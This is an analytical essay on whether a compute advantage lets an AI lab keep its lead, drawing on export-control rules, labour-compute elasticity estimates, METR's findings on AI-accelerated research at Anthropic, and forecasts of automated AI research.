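A developer can train its model to imitate a stronger model's answers, a practice known as distillation. Suppose Alder spends $1 billion on experiments and training to produce a model that reasons well, and Birch pays for $5 million of its answers. Birch's model gets part of the benefit of Alder's $1 billion of compute, even though none of that compute is counted as Birch's. American labs have accused Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale. Distillation helps a follower catch up much more than it helps anyone get ahead, because the answers have to come from a model that already exists.

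Chinese firms have also trained models on chips rented in other countries, as Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. American law already required a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company abroad, as US export officials repeated in guidance in May (BIS, 2026). But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a Singaporean or Malaysian one.

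Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is the best known of the firms that rent computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China. Its purchases from Nvidia reportedly total $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

Nobody has a reliable total for the compute that Chinese labs rent, but it could be large. Estimates of the capacity that the new US rule will push back onto the market range from about 300 megawatts to a gigawatt. If that capacity were all GB200s, it would equal 360,000 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, compared with the 1 million that Chinese companies owned. The true figure is likely lower, because many of the chips are probably older and some served other customers. Still, Chinese labs may have had considerably more compute than the ownership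 figures show. Smuggled chips add more, though the known amounts are smaller.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The US Commerce Department moved to close the rental route on 16 November 2026. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the main terms:

- Suppliers need a licence for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that serves companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries, above a set amount of computing power.
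- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one.
- Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports.
- Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". US export rules work out a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100:

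- 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit is equivalent to about 300 GB200s, or a little over four of Nvidia's 72-chip systems. A Chinese start-up could test ideas or serve a modest number of users while staying below it, but could not train a frontier model.

The rule also makes data centres identify their end users, including companies that Chinese owners control indirectly. It could be hard to enforce because the same chips can recommend videos in the evening and train a language model overnight. Alibaba has warned that the rule may affect some of its data-centre plans abroad. The Commerce Department has not estimated how much computing power is involved (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026).

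Existing data centres have until at least mid-February 2027 to comply with the rule, so it had no effect on any of the models compared here. It may eventually provide better evidence than any ranking. If the Chinese lag grows well beyond seven months in late 2027, Chinese labs probably relied heavily on rented compute. If the lag stays the same, either Chinese labs need less compute than their American rivals think, or Chinese-made chips have replaced the rented compute. Alibaba's capital spending was $7.6 billion in the quarter to September, up 60% from a year earlier.

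### How long leads last

Labs have found it much harder to keep the lead than to take it. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record on 31 March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 on 16 April.

Compute has not given any lab a long lead since GPT-4, but no lab has had much more of it than all its rivals. The short leads of the past two years are a poor guide to what would happen if one lab had ten times as much as the next. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so it may miss better models that labs have not released.

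### Offering a capability widely

Compute matters most directly after a lab has built a good model, because every answer the model gives uses chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (1 June 2026) reported an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the world's capacity to serve AI models is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold.

A lab that runs short of computing power has to charge more, limit its customers or rent from someone else. Google limited Meta's use of Gemini, and Anthropic rented from SpaceX, though Google and Anthropic both had good models. A lab with an equally good model and a tenth of the chips could offer it only to a few customers or at a very high price.

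An open-weight developer can avoid this limit by letting others run its model. Anyone with suitable chips can offer DeepSeek's or Moonshot's models, and competition keeps prices low. Tunguz calculated in July that the typical leading open-weight model cost about 15% less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% less. But the developer earns little from most of that use, so it has less to spend on its next chips. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

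## Whether automated research would make a compute lead last

Rival labs have usually caught up with a new leader within months. That could change if AI takes over much of the research, because a lab could then turn its chips into research staff. The argument runs like this:

1. AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI.
2. These systems run on chips, so a lab with more chips can have more AI researchers.
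3. The same lab can run more experiments to test their ideas.
4. It therefore improves its models faster than its rivals do.
5. Its better models are also better researchers, so its lead grows.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made this case briefly in early 2025, writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Whitfill and Wu (2025) quote the remark in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and then examine the third step, which depends on how much progress researchers can make without more chips for experiments.

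### How labour and compute combine

Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula from economics for producing something with two inputs:

F = (γ × K^r + (1 − γ) × L^r)^(1 ÷ r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

- F is the lab's research output.
- K is the compute it uses for experiments.
- L is its research labour, whether human or AI.
- γ is the weight on compute, between zero and one.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution.

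When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is high, a lab short of chips can compensate with more thought, for example by designing smaller experiments or choosing them more carefully. If it is zero, the lab needs labour and experiments in a fixed proportion, as a taxi company needs a driver for every car, and extra labour doesn't help without more experiments.

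### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute as the prices of the two changed. They used 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. Their first version of the formula gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour can replace compute fairly easily. Their second gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (an elasticity can't be negative). If the elasticity were zero, extra labour would be useless without extra experiments.

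The first version measures compute by the number of calculations, and the second by how many experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models. If the price of a calculation halves while the newest model needs four times as many calculations, an experiment near the size of that model costs twice as much.

Over the decade, labs spent a growing share of their money on compute as calculations became much cheaper relative to researchers, which is how buyers behave when one input can replace another. But labs also spent a growing share on near-frontier experiments, even though these became more expensive relative to researchers. Buyers do that when they need both inputs together.

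The second version probably describes frontier research better, since an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training each year. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and the second estimate could be badly wrong if that number did change. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research.

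### A threefold advantage in chips

OpenAI had nearly three times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025. Suppose Alder, the large hypothetical developer, has the same advantage over Birch, the small one. Each has 100 equally good researchers, and labour and compute have equal weight. If people do all the research and the elasticity is one, Alder's advantage in research output is:

- √3 × √1 ≈ 1.7

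Now suppose Birch can also run AI systems that do the work of 100 researchers. Alder has three times the chips, so its AI systems do the work of 300. Counting people, Alder has 400 researchers to Birch's 200:

- √3 × √2 ≈ 2.4

If AI systems did the work of 10,000 researchers at Birch and 30,000 at Alder, the 100 people at each company would hardly matter. Alder would have about three times Birch's labour and compute, and so about three times its output. The table shows Alder's advantage for other elasticities, assuming that Birch starts with labour and compute in balance.

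| Elasticity | People do all the research | AI does half of Birch's research | AI does nearly all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 2.58 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Alder's advantage therefore depends less on the disputed elasticity as AI does more of the work. With only human staff, the effect of Alder's extra chips ranges from no gain in output to almost doubling it, but with nearly all AI staff, they triple output in every row.

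There are two exceptions. The first is that some research tasks may still need a person, which could hold back both companies equally. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by letting the share of human-only tasks shrink as AI improves. The other is that, in Whitfill and Wu's second version, if Alder uses its extra chips to train models three times as large, each near-frontier experiment needs three times the compute. Alder can then run no more of these experiments than Birch, and at an elasticity of zero it has no advantage in research output, though it still has the larger model.

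### How diminishing returns narrow the gap

Three times the research output does not make a model three times as good. Whitfill and Wu write the speed at which a lab's algorithms improve as:

speed = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, meaning how much a lab gets out of each chip, and θ is a constant. λ and φ describe diminishing returns. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work when λ is below one, and each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last when φ is below one.

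If both companies' research output stayed constant, Alder's advantage in algorithm quality would level off at 3^(λ ÷ (1 − φ)). Nobody has measured λ or φ well for AI research, so these values are only illustrations:

- No duplication, φ = 0: 3^1 = 3
- Some duplication (λ = 0.7), φ = 0: 3^0.7 ≈ 2.2
- The same duplication, with ideas harder to find (φ = −0.4): 3^0.5 ≈ 1.7

In the last case, Alder does three times the research and ends up with algorithms 1.7 times as good. It can also train its models on three times as much compute, which brings its total advantage to about 5.2 times (3 × 1.7).

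This leaves out the fifth step of the argument, in which better algorithms let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips. That feedback could make progress faster and faster even if the lab never bought another chip. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this depends on the elasticity:

- Above one, progress accelerates without limit if φ + λ is more than one.
- At exactly one, it does so if φ + (1 − γ) × λ is more than one.
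- Below one, it does so only if φ is more than one, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible.

For example, if φ is 0.5, λ is 0.7 and the weights are equal, the first sum is 1.2 and the second is 0.85. Progress would keep accelerating at an elasticity of 2.58 but not at an elasticity of 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four shortages that could weaken the feedback: human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, and compute for training. The last three are shortages of chips, so the lab with the most chips would probably run into them last.

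In reality, both companies would keep buying chips. If each quadrupled its fleet every year, Birch would reach Alder's present size after 12 × ln 3 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 9.5 months. If chips did nearly all the research and no ideas passed between the two, Birch would make each discovery about 9.5 months after Alder. Automation would not lengthen that delay, but the same delay would leave Birch further behind in capability if progress were faster. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the delay equals about 11 points, almost four times the gap between Google DeepMind and the two leaders in October 2026.

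### METR's findings at Anthropic

AI assistance already seems to be speeding up research at at least one frontier lab. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

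The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up.

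The size of the speed-up is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

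Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that the material could speed up other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the redactions cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's conclusion that nothing obvious will prevent further acceleration in the next year.

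Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more research labour a doubling would take. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and training compute is the other. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
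2. Labour is only one input to better algorithms. With equal weights and an elasticity of one, labour has to rise by the square of that, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure needed by now may be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about 12 times, which fits, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute were 0.5, with equal weights on each, unlimited labour could only double research output while experiment compute followed its previous trend. If Cotra's figures are right, the true elasticity is probably above 0.5, and Whitfill and Wu's estimate of zero looks wrong.

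However, this conclusion depends on how much research compute Anthropic added. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. After accounting for the added compute, he attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI assistance. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under that formula, quadrupling research compute would make progress about 1.9 times as fast (4^0.45) with no extra labour.

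METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from compute for experiments. But Karthik Tadepalli infers the extra research compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from records of what it used. If he is right, a compute lead matters even more than METR's figures imply, because chips would account for much of what METR credits to AI researchers.

METR studied only one lab, Anthropic, so its results can't show that automated research widens a lead. If every frontier lab had doubled its speed, their order would be the same. Anthropic also probably had less compute than OpenAI, so its speed-up is not an example of the lab with the most compute extending its lead.

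### OpenAI's figures on its agents

OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, can now do many short research jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 they completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code.

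The 46% does not mean that agents do 46% of OpenAI's research, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably keep the ones they expect an agent to get wrong. Someone also has to check the results. OpenAI says humans are "still central to AI development".

The company also tracks how much code its researchers change. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, explains why this is a poor measure of research speed. When code becomes quicker to write, people write more of it and test more ideas, but they may find good ideas about as often as before. If other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double the output of a researcher who used to spend half the day on that other work.

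OpenAI's figures on AI use help show how much compute automated research needs. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000. For an illustrative staff of 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year:

- At $2,400 a day each: $600 million a year, or 1.2% of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026
- At $23,000 a day each: $5.75 billion a year, or 11.5%

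Even the second figure is too high as a share of compute, because list prices should include a profit, so AI researchers still seem to use a small part of OpenAI's chips. Birch could give 100 researchers the median amount of AI for $60 million a year, which a well-funded start-up can afford. For now, a compute gap probably matters more for experiments and training than for the number of AI researchers.

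However, Birch would have to use released models. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have stronger models internally than the public can buy, and says they run their AI with something like 10,000 times more compute than outsiders do. That figure is loose, but a lab that uses its best model for months before anyone else can buy it has a research advantage that others can't get with money alone.

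### How a better model pays for more chips

A lead can also sustain itself through sales, because a better model attracts customers whose payments buy chips for the next model. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd attributes the increase mainly to Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold.

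Anthropic's growth in 2026 is an example of the loop. Its annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion by May, Epoch AI reports, and its quarterly spending on compute roughly tripled between the first quarter and the third. But Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI. Sales go to the lab with the better product, which may not be the lab with the most compute, so the loop can shrink a compute lead as easily as extend it.

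The loop is also slow. Anthropic arranges most of its compute at least a year ahead, but recent leads in capability have lasted only a few months. By the time a lab receives the chips it bought with revenue from a popular model, a rival may have a more popular one. Competition from open-weight models also limits what a lab can charge, which leaves it less to spend on chips.

### What could shorten the lead

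The delay of nine and a half months assumes that Birch learns nothing from Alder, but researchers change jobs and publish papers. If Alder's methods took six months to reach Birch, Alder's lead in algorithms could not last much longer than that, however many AI researchers it had. Alder could still train larger models. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence suggests that rivals could use such information and that labs can keep at least some of it secret.

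Birch could also train its model on answers from Alder's model, but only after Alder released that model. If Alder kept its best model for internal research, Birch would have none of that model's answers to copy. Alder would lose sales and so have less money for chips, but its AI researchers could keep working on the next model.

Limited chip production would eventually slow every lab's growth. This would not necessarily help the followers, because they would take longer to reach the leader's present size. If both fleets doubled each year instead of quadrupling, Birch would need 19 months to reach Alder's present size (12 × ln 3 ÷ ln 2), twice as long. Birch would gain from a shortage only if it slowed Alder's growth more than its own, for example because Alder was already using most of the available chips.

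A leading lab might also choose to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. Holding back a finished model would do little to slow research inside the lab. Stopping a training run or cutting the chips available for experiments would do more, and Tadepalli thinks his analysis favours rules that restrict research compute. A lab that slowed down alone would give up its lead, so a voluntary slowdown is hard to sustain unless rivals join in.

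### What forecasters expect

Most forecasters have predicted how fast research will speed up rather than which lab will benefit. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. Mowshowitz thinks AI that can improve itself without people could be less than a year away, but says bottlenecks or the labs choosing to stop could prevent it. Todd, whom he quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. He considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. If they are right, even a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability, which Amodei's argument depends on.

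In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, because in his view labour grew faster and compute did not. Tadepalli disputes this premise. Davidson still expects that a shortage of compute for experiments could slow progress later, and says the outcome "could go either way".

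Recent forecasts have been too low. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. That is a reason to take the faster predictions seriously, but one year of surprises is weak evidence of whether the acceleration will compound.

Davidson also expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, even if the pace never accelerates further. At that speed, Birch's delay of nine and a half months would put it 22 to 33 points behind Alder on the Epoch Capabilities Index, instead of 11. Birch would still reach each level nine and a half months after Alder, but a customer or government choosing between their models on any given day would see a much wider gap than the one between today's labs.
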